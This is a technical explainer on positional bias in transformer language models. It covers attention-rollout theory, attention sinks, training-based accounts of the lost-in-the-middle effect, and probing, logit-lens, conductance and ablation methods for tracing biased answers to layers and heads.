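With four layers, the U shape is already gone. An even split at every layer only delays the collapse, so it can't accurately describe a trained model with 30 or more layers whose last tokens still have a lot of influence.

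Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let the split vary from layer to layer. They replace each attention matrix with

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $I$ leaves every token as it is and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on attention. They prove that influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit as layers are added, and that it doesn't if the sum stays finite. The proof needs boundedness conditions like those of Wu and colleagues. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so neither limit applies to it directly, but the total amount of mixing still determines how far influence has moved towards the start.

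The finite-depth result assumes that, for any $k$, a later token never gives more of its attention to the first $k$ tokens than an earlier token does. Average attention patterns in the models studied very nearly meet this condition. When it holds, adding layers can only shift influence towards the start. Smaller values of $\lambda_t$ and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift influence towards the end.

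These three drifts can combine into a U shape, but don't have to. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the last token attends almost entirely to the middle one, which attends almost entirely to itself. In a continuous version of the rollout with a total mixing of 2, the middle token has 84% of the influence.

To estimate $\lambda_t$, they compare the sizes of the vectors that each layer adds together. If $X^{(t-1)}$ is the residual stream before the attention step, $a$ the attention output and $X^{(t)}$ their sum, then

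$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|a\| + \|X^{(t)}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}$$

The double bars stand for length, taken over all tokens and coordinates. The formula averages two measures of attention's contribution, the length of its output and the increase in the stream's length, then divides by the stream's length after the layer. For example, if the stream has length 10 before the layer and 11 after it, and the attention output has length 2, the two measures are 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5, so $\lambda_t$ is 1.5/11, or about 0.14.

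### How well the theory matches trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, five using ALiBi and five using RoPE. They ran each model on 256-token extracts from three text collections, which makes 30 comparisons. To measure a token's actual influence, they calculated how strongly a small change to its input vector would affect the probability of the model's predicted next token. They then compared the average curve with the predicted one by measuring how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one curve into the other, on a scale where 1 is the full length of the prompt.

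The average distance was 0.09 for the method, compared with 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half split. Measuring influence by blanking out one token at a time, instead of using gradients, gave a similar average distance of 0.10 for the method. The two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06.

With 2,048 tokens, their method was still the closest for every model, but sometimes by only a small margin. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, their method's distance was 0.14 and the fixed split's was 0.15.

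It is less clear how much of this is due to architecture. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the fixed distance penalties, and still got distances between 0.02 and 0.19. That is good evidence for a structural effect. They couldn't do the same for RoPE, which rotates the content vectors, so they averaged each trained model's real attention patterns and weighted them by what the heads wrote to the residual stream. Those patterns are partly learned. The $\lambda_t$ are also partly learned for both kinds of model, because training determines the size of each layer's output.

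The formula for $\lambda_t$ also matters. A simpler formula, which divides the attention output's length by the sum of the two input lengths, raised the average distance from 0.10 to 0.24. It did worse for all five RoPE models but better for three of the five ALiBi models.

In a more demanding test, Herasimchyk and colleagues used their method to predict the effect of changing the models. They multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models, then measured the share of influence held by the first and last 26 tokens. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in all 24 cases, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were often far too large. For example, the method predicted that weakening attention in SmolLM3 would raise the last tokens' share by 9.6 percentage points, but it rose by 0.9. The researchers suggest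 that the predictions were off because the change also alters what later layers do, which a fixed rollout can't capture.

An investigator can calculate $\lambda_t$ for each layer from an ordinary run of the model. Layers with high values have the most scope to move influence between positions. The theory doesn't predict whether that influence changes an answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues have not yet connected their curves to accuracy on retrieval tasks, and the theory leaves out MLPs and normalisation steps.

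### How absolute position gets into RoPE models

Trained models that use RoPE can tell the 50th token from the 100th, even though RoPE encodes only the distance between tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this ability to two sources.

One is the softmax. Suppose the score for a token $d$ steps back is always $f(d)$. Counting positions from zero, the attention weight is

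$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the sum $Z_i$ gains a term with each new token. If all scores are equal, the weight on the preceding token is 1/2 for the second token and 1/100 for the hundredth. The effect fades when heads favour nearby tokens. If scores drop by 0.5 with each token of distance, $Z_i$ is 1.61 for the second token and within 1% of its final value of 2.54 by the tenth.

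The other source is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral models put a special beginning-of-sequence marker there, which makes this vector identical for every prompt. Ruscio and colleagues checked eight prompts and found no variation. The vector is about 14 times longer than is typical for a token in the middle of a prompt. Later tokens take in some of this constant vector through attention, and the amount can depend on how many other tokens they can attend to, which would leave a trace of position in the residual stream.

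To measure the leak, they first predicted each attention score from distance alone, allowing any value for each distance. They then added the two absolute positions and measured how much more of the variation this explained. Across Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, the increase was 25 to 31 percentage points for the first five tokens of a passage, but less than 4 points from the 13th token onwards. The leak they measured therefore occurs mostly at the start of the prompt and is unlikely to explain much about documents thousands of tokens later.

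Ruscio and colleagues separate the causal mask's contribution from the residual stream's by removing the mask, which gives every token the same number of terms in its sum. They attribute any remaining leakage of position information to the residual stream.

The exact split is doubtful. The scores were measured before the softmax, so a layer's softmax can affect only the scores in later layers, through the residual stream. The models were also never trained without a mask. The result depends on the averaging too. Mistral-7B kept 12% of its leakage when the average was taken over heads, 51% for the first five tokens, and 66% when the ratio was averaged over layers.

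They also tested the role of the first token. With the mask removed, replacing the marker's input vector in Llama-3.2-3B cut the remaining leakage among the first five tokens by 40%. This suggests that the marker matters. But without the mask, the first token can attend to the whole prompt, so its vector is no longer the constant described above. Overwriting the first token's vector at every layer increased the leakage by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues think this is because the replacement varied between prompts, while the original was constant.

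The leak of position information seems to be spread across many components. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the single direction that best predicted position reduced the leak by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the first token reduced it by 8%, less than the 17% reduction from switching off 52 random heads.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws a large share of attention from many other tokens regardless of the text's content. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the mask, because the first token is the only one that every other token can always reach. In their small networks, sinks formed on the first token under a causal mask and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask, as earlier researchers had found in full-sized models.

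The mask can't be the whole explanation, because sinks also depend on which token is at the position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved Llama-3.2-1B's beginning-of-sequence marker from position 0 to position 8, the strongest head gave position 8 an average of 92% of its attention. Position 0 still got up to 59%. With no marker and a random uncommon word at position 0, that position got less than 5%. In Qwen2.5-3B, which doesn't use a marker, whatever token came first became a sink.

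Sinks don't appear to collect information about the text. Ruscio and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a token's vector which of four topics a passage was about. It did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention, and it worked best at positions that received almost none.

The sink does pass on information about which token it is. In Qwen2.5-3B, the choice of first token explained 91% of the variation in one head's output along its main direction. In order tests, swapping two options therefore changes this signal if it also changes the first token of the prompt. Starting every prompt with the same instruction avoids the problem.

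### The case for training

*Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) argues that the U shape is an adaptation to what models have to retrieve during training. Some of that material may be anywhere in the context, but models need recent text more often.

Researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama from random starting weights on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Each model saw a list of 64 nouns. In free recall, it had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven nouns. A third group of models had to do both tasks for every list.

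The free-recall models recalled nearly every noun, but they tended to start with the first and work forwards. The running-span models favoured the end of the list, as expected, because their task most often required the last nouns. When the GPT-2 models had to do both tasks, their accuracy formed a U-shaped curve across the list. The Llama model's accuracy stayed almost perfect throughout, although it now began its recall from either end. Results were similar on a task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which the models completed a sequence, but Llama's curve was a much shallower U.

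Training demands explain the recency in these results better than the primacy, because free recall requires every noun equally. Salvatore and colleagues think the primacy comes from reading the list in order. Primacy also appeared in a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and has no attention mask, but not in T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to the whole list. The T5 result fits Wu and colleagues' account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the mask because T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways as well.

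Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted the attention sinks. Wherever a head gave the first token more than 80% of its attention on average, they applied dropout to the whole attention layer, randomly removing part of its output. Free recall got worse across the list, most of all for the first noun. The models that had learned both tasks also did worse, and the GPT-2 models lost their U shape. Performance on running span did not change significantly.

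Dropout on a whole layer also disrupts the layer's other functions. As a check, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention at other positions, and this harmed recall only near those positions, which supports a special role for the first token in recalling long lists. The contrast with running span is weaker evidence, since a task that needs at most seven nouns may be easier for a damaged model.

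Wu and colleagues' own experiments also support a role for training data. They trained two-layer networks on data in which the match was always first, always in the middle, always last, or equally often first and last. Only the data split between first and last produced a U-shaped bias, and only in networks with a position encoding. Networks with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the start but not the end.

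### What would tell the accounts apart

The two accounts partly concern different things. Herasimchyk and colleagues predict how much each token influences the output, while Salvatore and colleagues measure whether the model can retrieve it. A token in the middle can have less influence on average and still be retrieved when a question requires it. The free-recall models had the same causal mask and residual path as any other GPT-2 and still recalled nearly the whole list, which shows that this is possible, at least for 64 nouns.

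One test is to look at a model before training has had time to shape it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) measured influence in Qwen2-0.5B over the first 100 training steps, using 2,048-token inputs. The U-shaped pattern was present from the start, and the middle fell further behind the end over those steps.

This is strong evidence that architecture alone can produce a U-shaped influence curve, but it doesn't justify Chowdhury's conclusion that the lost-in-the-middle effect is inevitable. One hundred steps is a tiny part of pretraining, the curve measures influence, not accuracy, and the theory behind it assumes the same even attention and constant residual mixing as the toy calculation above. Herasimchyk and colleagues' counterexample shows that other attention patterns don't produce a U.

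A more decisive experiment would train copies of one architecture on datasets that differ only in whether the useful information is spread evenly, concentrated at both ends, or concentrated in the middle. Researchers would record influence and retrieval accuracy from the first training step to the last. If architecture dominates, all the copies should keep a dip in the middle even after long training, whereas if training dominates, each copy's accuracy curve should come to match where the useful information is in its data. The copies might also reach similar accuracy but learn the middle positions more slowly, which would mean the architecture creates a handicap that enough training can overcome.

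Repeating the experiment with a different mask, encoding or residual strength would show how much each contributes. In existing models, researchers could scale the attention outputs as Herasimchyk and colleagues did and check whether retrieval accuracy changes along with influence, a link their theory does not yet establish.

The present evidence best fits a combination of architecture and training. The mask and residual path probably bias an untrained model towards the start and end of its input, and training then strengthens or weakens the effect of that bias on the model's answers.

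Neither account explains much of the bias between answer options. Two options in a list may be only a few tokens apart, and an average influence curve over hundreds of tokens changes little over that distance. A fixed preference for earlier or later positions also can't explain why the bias of Dimino and colleagues' largest model changed direction with the question. The architecture and weights were the same for every question, so the difference must come from how the model processed the wording. Finding it requires examining the model's activations on those prompts.

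## Reading position information layer by layer

The easiest way to examine a model's activations is to record them during ordinary runs, without changing the network. Researchers can then train a probe to recover position from a layer's vectors, check which positions the attention heads attend to, or calculate how much the output depends on the vector at each position. These methods can give different results for the same layer, because a layer can contain information that has no effect on the output.

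### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Suppose they want to know whether a layer registers each item's place in a list. They run many prompts, save the residual-stream vector $x$ at every item, and fit a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each place $c$. The probe's probability for place $c$ is

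$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top x + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{c'}^\top x + b_{c'}}}$$

If the probe beats chance on new prompts, the layer contains position information that a weighted sum can extract. A failed probe is less informative, since the information could be present in a more complicated form.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared versions of a 665-million-parameter model with different attention and position encodings, using prompts that list 20 objects, each in a different box. For each version, they trained a probe on 1,000 prompts to identify a box's place in the list from its vector at layer 15, then tested it on another 1,000, where chance accuracy is 5%. The probe was right 94.8% of the time when every layer used RoPE, but 82.7% when half the layers attended only to the last 128 tokens and the other half had no position encoding. A control probe trained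 to identify the object in each box scored about 99% on both versions, so the drop was specific to position.

The accuracy a probe can reach by guessing depends on how common each class is, so it isn't always one divided by the number of classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to recognise hidden states that give the right answer when copied into another run. Only 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's states do so on average, so a probe could be 83% accurate by always predicting failure. Instead of accuracy, the paper reports how well the probe ranks successful states above unsuccessful ones. It also keeps all the states from one chain of reasoning together, in either the training data or the test data. Position probes need the same precaution, because vectors from one prompt resemble one another.

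A powerful probe can also score highly by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by training probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. In a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network.

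Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Small differences in probe accuracy are therefore weak evidence about where a model stores information. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that low selectivity leaves open what the probe relied on.

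The most likely shortcut for a position probe is content that tends to appear in one place. Stories often open with the same phrases, and the first option in a multiple-choice list usually has the letter A, so a probe may detect the phrase or the letter instead of the position. Researchers can remove this shortcut by shuffling the content and rotating the labels, and they can also compare copies of the same input. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) compares 64 repetitions and finds that the differences between positions grow from layer to layer and reach the output logits.

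Probes can also test Ruscio and colleagues' claim that part of the absolute position information in RoPE models comes from the causal mask. If so, RoPE models without the mask should contain less of this information. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tests encoders, which lack the mask, so every token can attend to the whole text. It uses probes to predict a token's position among 512 and reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that the probe explains. With RoPE, $R^2$ did not exceed 0.32 in any layer. With absolute position vectors, it was 0.99 in the first two layers and 0.82 in the fifth, then dropped sharply in the last. The low RoPE scores fit Ruscio and colleagues' account, but isolating the mask's effect would require a matched pair of models with and without it.

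### "Know but don't tell"

In a long context, researchers can probe the final token's representation for the location of the evidence. The final token's own position doesn't indicate that location, so the model has to match the question to a document before information about that document's position can reach the end of the prompt.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, ran this test on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. In one task, the prompt contained 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. In the other, the prompt contained 30 documents and a question that only one of them answered. The researchers put the relevant pair or document in 11 different places and generated 10,000 prompts for each place. They then trained a probe at every layer to identify the place, which guessing would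 get right 9% of the time, and tested it on pairs and documents that were not in its training data.

In the task with pairs, there was always a layer where the probe was almost perfect, even on prompts the model answered wrongly. In the document task, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's own answers wherever the document was. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell".

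The name is stronger than the evidence supports. Choosing among 11 places is easier than writing out an answer, so the probe could score higher even if the model used everything it had found. Taking the probe's score from its best layer also favours the probe. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may locate a document and still fail to turn its contents into an answer. Their result does show that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to find the evidence.

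*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) found a similar gap with a fairer comparison. A probe on Qwen3.5-9B was 48.8 points more accurate than the model's scoring of the candidate answers. Reading the logits of the answer labels at the same position recovered 23.7 of those points. Probes with randomised labels stayed at chance, so the method wasn't finding patterns in noise, but the probe had the advantage of being trained on the task.

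Lu and colleagues also found that when the evidence was in the middle, its location took more layers to become readable. In prompts with up to 50 documents, positions where the probe's accuracy peaked at a later layer tended to have lower answer accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that the delay causes the errors, since a document in the middle may leave a weaker trace, which would take more layers to detect and be harder to use.

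They used the logit lens to see when the answer itself emerged. This method applies the model's output matrix to the final token's vector after each layer, as if that layer were the last. Up to layer 20, the probability of the right answer followed almost the same curve wherever the document was. It then rose sharply when the document came last, but by the final layer that position had the lowest probability. A positional preference seen halfway through the network can therefore reverse before the model answers.

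### Attention profiles

An attention profile records how much attention each part of the prompt receives. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) averaged the attention from the question's tokens to the tokens of each document. In all ten models they tested, documents at the start and end of the list received more attention than those in the middle, a pattern they call the attention basin.

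The basin disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". They conclude that models detect the documents as a set and favour the edges of that set. This is plausible, but labels and punctuation can attract attention, and removing them may flatten the profile for that reason alone. A better test would blur the boundaries between documents while keeping the same number and type of tokens.

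Yi and colleagues then split the expected attention to position $p$ in layer $\ell$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha_p^{(\ell)}\bigr] = f(p) + \epsilon_p^{(\ell)}, \qquad \rho(\ell) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl[\epsilon_p^{(\ell)}\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl[f(p)\bigr]}$$

Here $f(p)$ is a U-shaped preference over positions, and $\epsilon_p^{(\ell)}$ depends on content. When $\rho(\ell)$ is below 1, position accounts for more of the variation than content does. The paper claims that this holds in every layer up to some depth, after which content accounts for more.

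The proof largely assumes its conclusion. It uses the same $f(p)$ for every layer, so $\rho$ can rise only if the content part varies more in deeper layers, and the proof assumes that it does. If the positional preference also changed with depth, position could dominate in a deep layer, or content could dominate in a shallow one.

A sum can describe averages over many prompts, but within a single prompt, position and content combine differently. The softmax turns sums of scores into products. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, derives this form for the first layer of GPT-2 Small:

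$$a_{ni} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{ni}\,\text{content}_{ni}}{\sum_{j \le n} \text{pos}_{nj}\,\text{content}_{nj}}$$

The first factor is the weight that position $i$ would get if all tokens were identical, and the second depends on the token at that position. Suppose two positions have positional weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If their content factors are equal, they get 80% and 20% of the attention. If the second token's content factor is four times as large as the first's, each gets 50%. The first position loses 30 percentage points even though the positional weights have not changed.

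For the six heads that Gibson analysed, the approximation typically misplaced only about 5% of the attention. It applies to the first layer of a model with absolute position vectors. Deeper layers receive vectors in which attention has already mixed position and content, so the two are harder to separate.

### The reranking test

Yi and colleagues' main evidence for the role of shallow layers is a reranking test. They retrieved five documents for each question, used attention from a chosen layer to decide where the most important document should go, and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest with attention from the shallowest layers.

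Building on this, their method, AttnRank, averages attention in the shallowest layer over about 400 prompts to find which slots get the most. For each new question, it puts the most relevant document in the slot with the most attention, the second most relevant in the slot with the second most, and so on. Yi and colleagues compared it with simpler orders on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The table gives average accuracy over the ten models, in per cent.

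| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 |

AttnRank gains about two points over a random order. But putting the most relevant document last, next to the question, needs no attention data and achieves nearly half of that gain on HotpotQA and most of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Putting the best documents at both ends does worse than a random order on 2WikiMultiHopQA, though it should work well if the attention basin determined accuracy.

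These results suggest that attention in shallow layers helps predict which slots a model uses well, but they don't show that the bias originates in those layers. Attention there may just be a cleaner signal of a preference that other parts of the network produce or strengthen.

### Why presence and attention differ from influence

A probe tests what a layer represents, "independent of whether the model uses this information", as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. Enouen and Galhotra's box experiment found a large gap between what a model represents and what it uses. They copied activations between prompts so that the answer would reveal how the model had retrieved the box. In the version with RoPE in every layer, the answer followed the box's place in the list in 17.6% of cases and the object's name in 56.6%, yet the probe could read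 the box's place 94.8% of the time.

Attention weights have a similar limitation. A head adds the following to token $i$'s residual stream:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Each token's contribution is therefore its attention weight multiplied by a vector, and that vector can be short. A token with 90% of the attention and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. One with 10% of the attention and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much.

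Even a large contribution from a head may not affect the answer. Another head can cancel it, or it can change every option's logit by the same amount. And because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens, a head that attends to one word may be receiving information about another.

Yi and colleagues offer a proof that more attention to the correct document raises the probability of the correct answer. The proof assumes that the documents' representations don't overlap and that the vector a head takes from the correct document points towards the answer, which leaves out most of these complications. They also tried all six orders of two relevant documents and one irrelevant one, and accuracy was higher when the relevant documents got the most attention. But this is a correlation, because changing the order affects much more than attention.

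### Conductance

Conductance measures how much of a model's output passes through each position at a given layer. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh used it to study ordinary next-word prediction in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. The calculation starts from an input in which every token's vector is zero, then scales the vectors up to their real values as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Let $f$ be the logit of the predicted token and $z_d(\alpha)$ be coordinate $d$ of the vector at position $s$ in layer $\ell$ when the input is at scale $\alpha$. The conductance of that position is

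$$C_\ell(s) = \int_0^1 \Bigl(\sum_{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_d}\; z_d'(\alpha)\Bigr)\, d\alpha$$

A coordinate's contribution depends on how strongly the logit responds to it and how quickly it changes as the input scales up. If a coordinate rises from 0 to 2 and each unit adds 3 to the logit, it contributes 6. Unlike an attention weight, this measure reflects everything between the layer and the output. The researchers rescale the contributions so that they add up to 1 in each layer.

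Some words tend to appear at certain positions, such as the start of a sentence, which could make the position look important. To prevent this, Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window through each text, one word at a time, so that a word enters at the tenth position and moves step by step to the first. They left out words near the ends of the text that didn't pass through all ten positions, so every position contained the same words. Averaging over the words gives each layer a profile across the ten positions. The share of the first two positions is the primacy fraction, and the share of the last two is the recency fraction. Both would be 0.2 if every position mattered equally.

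The tests covered GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B, which learn absolute position vectors, and Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, which use RoPE. In all four, the recency fraction rose steadily with depth, from about 0.3 or 0.4 in the early layers to nearly 1 in the last. Primacy was weaker, peaking early and then settling at a lower level. It started above 0.25 in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but was low throughout Phi-2. GPT-Neo's primacy also fluctuated between early layers, probably because the model alternates between local and global attention.

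The rise in recency is partly inevitable. A transformer calculates the next token's logits from the last token's vector alone, so in the final layer no other position can have conductance. Before that, attention has to move useful information from earlier tokens to the last one. If information about the first word reaches the last token in layer 12, it counts toward the first position's conductance before layer 12 and the last position's afterwards. The recency fraction can therefore rise because of this transfer, even if the model's preference for recent words isn't growing. The early layers and the differences between models are more informative.

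The profiles were almost identical across eight texts and a scrambled version of one of them, with correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that grammar and meaning don't produce the general shape. However, profiles that share a large peak at the end will correlate strongly even if they differ elsewhere, so the correlations provide little evidence about the weaker primacy effect.

Function words such as "the" and "of" had a higher recency fraction than content words such as nouns and verbs through most of the layers, and content words had a higher primacy fraction. All four models showed both differences. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that function words matter most right next to the word the model is predicting, while content words supply context from further away. With 50-word windows, tried on two texts, the differences were limited to the early layers. The longer windows also showed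 a clearer dip in the middle.

None of this measures positional bias in answers, because moving a word through ordinary text changes what should come next. To study a choice between two options, one could replace $f$ with the difference between the options' logits and compare the profiles for the two orders of the options. The method takes a lot of compute for long prompts, since every window needs a forward and a backward pass for each layer.

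### Content and position in latent attention

Some architectures try to keep content and position apart. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention to reduce the memory that a model needs for the keys and values of earlier tokens. Instead of storing these separately for each head, the model stores a short vector $c$ that all heads share, plus a small key that carries position:

$$c = \mathrm{Norm}(W_D x), \quad k^{\text{content}} = W_K c, \quad v = W_V c, \quad k^{\text{position}} = \mathrm{RoPE}(W_R x)$$

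A head's full key joins the two parts. RoPE never acts on $c$, but $c$ could still contain position information because earlier layers may have written some into the residual stream $x$.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model of this type with 114 million parameters and probed it on children's stories. The probes predicted which sixteenth of a 128-token passage a token was in, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. At layer 12, accuracy was 21.7% from $c$ and 37.2% from the residual stream. Another probe, which predicted whether a token was a character, scored 95.5% on both.

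They conclude that $c$ represents only content and describe its position accuracy as close to chance. The results don't show such a clean separation, because 21.7% is more than three times chance, and its margin above chance is half that of the residual stream. Some of this accuracy may come from the words themselves, since children's stories often begin alike. Part of the drop from the residual stream may also be unrelated to position, since $c$ has a quarter as many coordinates and accuracy at identifying the token fell too, from 96.5% to 73.4%. The safest conclusion is that position is harder to read from $c$ with a linear probe. Even a complete separation wouldn't prevent positional bias, since each head would still use the position part of the key to compute its attention weights.

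To find out which layers matter, S and colleagues added noise to three early tokens. They measured how much $c$ changed in each layer and multiplied that change by the fall in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 scored highest. But the fall in probability is a single number for the whole run, so the score can't show whether a layer caused the error or merely changed at the same time.

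S and colleagues say that this test is correlational. A causal test would restore the original $c$ in one layer and check whether the prediction recovered. Their probes are also observational, as is their finding that $c$ uses more of its dimensions in layer 15 than in other layers. All the results come from one training run of a model more than 5,800 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so the layer numbers in particular may not carry over to other models.

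### Which method to use

| Question | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a layer contain position information? | Linear probe on new prompts with shuffled content | The model may not use the information |
| Has the model located the evidence? | Probe on the final token | Locating a document is easier than answering from it |
| Where do the heads look? | Attention profile | A large weight can carry a small contribution |
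| Which positions does the output depend on at this layer? | Conductance | A position's vector also contains information from other tokens |
| When does one option pull ahead? | Logit lens | The lead can reverse in later layers |
| Does a component cause the bias? | Ablation or activation patching | Both change the network, which can have side effects |

The logit lens takes little compute, so it is a good place to start when studying bias between two options. An investigator can run the same question in both orders and record how far Microsoft's logit is above Nvidia's after each layer. If this gap is $g_1$ when Microsoft comes first and $g_2$ when Nvidia does, the part that depends on the companies is $(g_1+g_2)/2$ and the part that depends on order is $(g_1-g_2)/2$. For example, if the gaps are 1.0 and −0.4, the company part is 0.3 in Microsoft's favor, and the order part is 0.7 in favor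 of whichever company comes first.

A layer where the order part jumps is a good candidate for closer study. Jumps in early layers are the least reliable, because training fits the output matrix to the last layer's vectors. A jump also doesn't identify the cause, since the layer may only be converting an earlier preference into a form that the output matrix can decode. To test for the cause, the investigator has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

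## Tracing a biased answer to layers and attention heads

To find what causes a positional bias, an investigator runs the same question with the answer options in both orders, removes or replaces one component of the model at a time, and checks how the answers change. Many components affect the answer for reasons unrelated to order. For example, switching off a head that retrieves which company is more profitable will also change the model's choice, so the measurement has to separate the effect of the options' order from the effect of their content.

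### Separating position from preference

Suppose a model has to choose between companies X and Y. Let $D_X$ be the logit of the first-listed company minus the logit of the second-listed one when X comes first, and let $D_Y$ be the same difference when Y comes first. If $b$ is the model's lean towards the first slot and $p$ is its preference for X, then

$$D_X = b + p, \quad D_Y = b - p \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{D_X + D_Y}{2}, \quad p = \frac{D_X - D_Y}{2}$$

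If $D_X$ is 3 and $D_Y$ is 1, the positional part is 2 and the preference for X is 1. The model picks whichever company comes first, even though it mildly prefers X. The split is the same as for Microsoft and Nvidia, except that the gap is now measured from the first-listed company to the second, so the positional part comes from the sum.

Suppose the investigator switches off a head and the differences become 1.2 and −0.8. The positional part has fallen to 0.2 and the preference is still 1, so the model chooses X in both orders. The table compares this head with two others that would also look important in a test with only one order.

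| Head switched off | Difference, X first | Difference, Y first | Positional part | Preference for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Carries position | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Carries the preference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strengthens both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When X comes first, removing these heads shrinks the difference by 1.8, 1.0 and 1.5. We can't tell from these three numbers which head carries position.

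The positional part for one pair may include effects specific to that pair, so it needs to be averaged over many pairs. If the options are labeled with letters, it also includes any preference the model has for particular letters.

A useful first step is to check that the same prompt gives the same answer twice. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small models that judged pairs of answers. On 100 pairs, repeating the original order never changed a verdict, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

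Shaik and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict, from a single ordering of a pair, whether swapping the order would flip the verdict. The probes scored a pair that flipped higher than one that didn't 62% to 85% of the time. They could help an investigator choose which comparisons to trace, but they don't locate the cause, and Shaik and colleagues don't claim that the models use the information the probes detect.

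### Following the gap through the layers

Applied to the last token's residual-stream vector $x^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$, the logit lens gives the gap between the options at that point:

$$D^{(\ell)} = (w_{\text{first}} - w_{\text{second}})^\top\, \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(x^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation step, and $w_{\text{first}}$ and $w_{\text{second}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two companies' names. If a name has several tokens, the calculation uses only the first, so the two names must start with different tokens.

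The lens reads the total that has built up so far. Direct logit attribution divides the final total among the components that produced it, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. The final normalisation divides this sum by a number $s$ that depends on its size. If $s$ stays fixed at its value from the full run, the contribution of component $c$ is

$$D_c = \frac{(w_{\text{first}} - w_{\text{second}})^\top o_c}{s}$$

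where $o_c$ is the vector that the component adds to the last token, and the rows $w$ include any fixed rescaling in the normalisation. The contributions of all the components and the original vector should add up to the model's actual logit difference, which is a useful check on the code. Suppose a head contributes 0.9 when X comes first and 0.7 when Y does. Its positional part is 0.8 and its preference part is 0.1.

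Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct contribution to the answer. If a head in layer 10 changes which company a head in layer 20 attends to, the method doesn't measure that effect, even if the bias begins in the layer 10 head.

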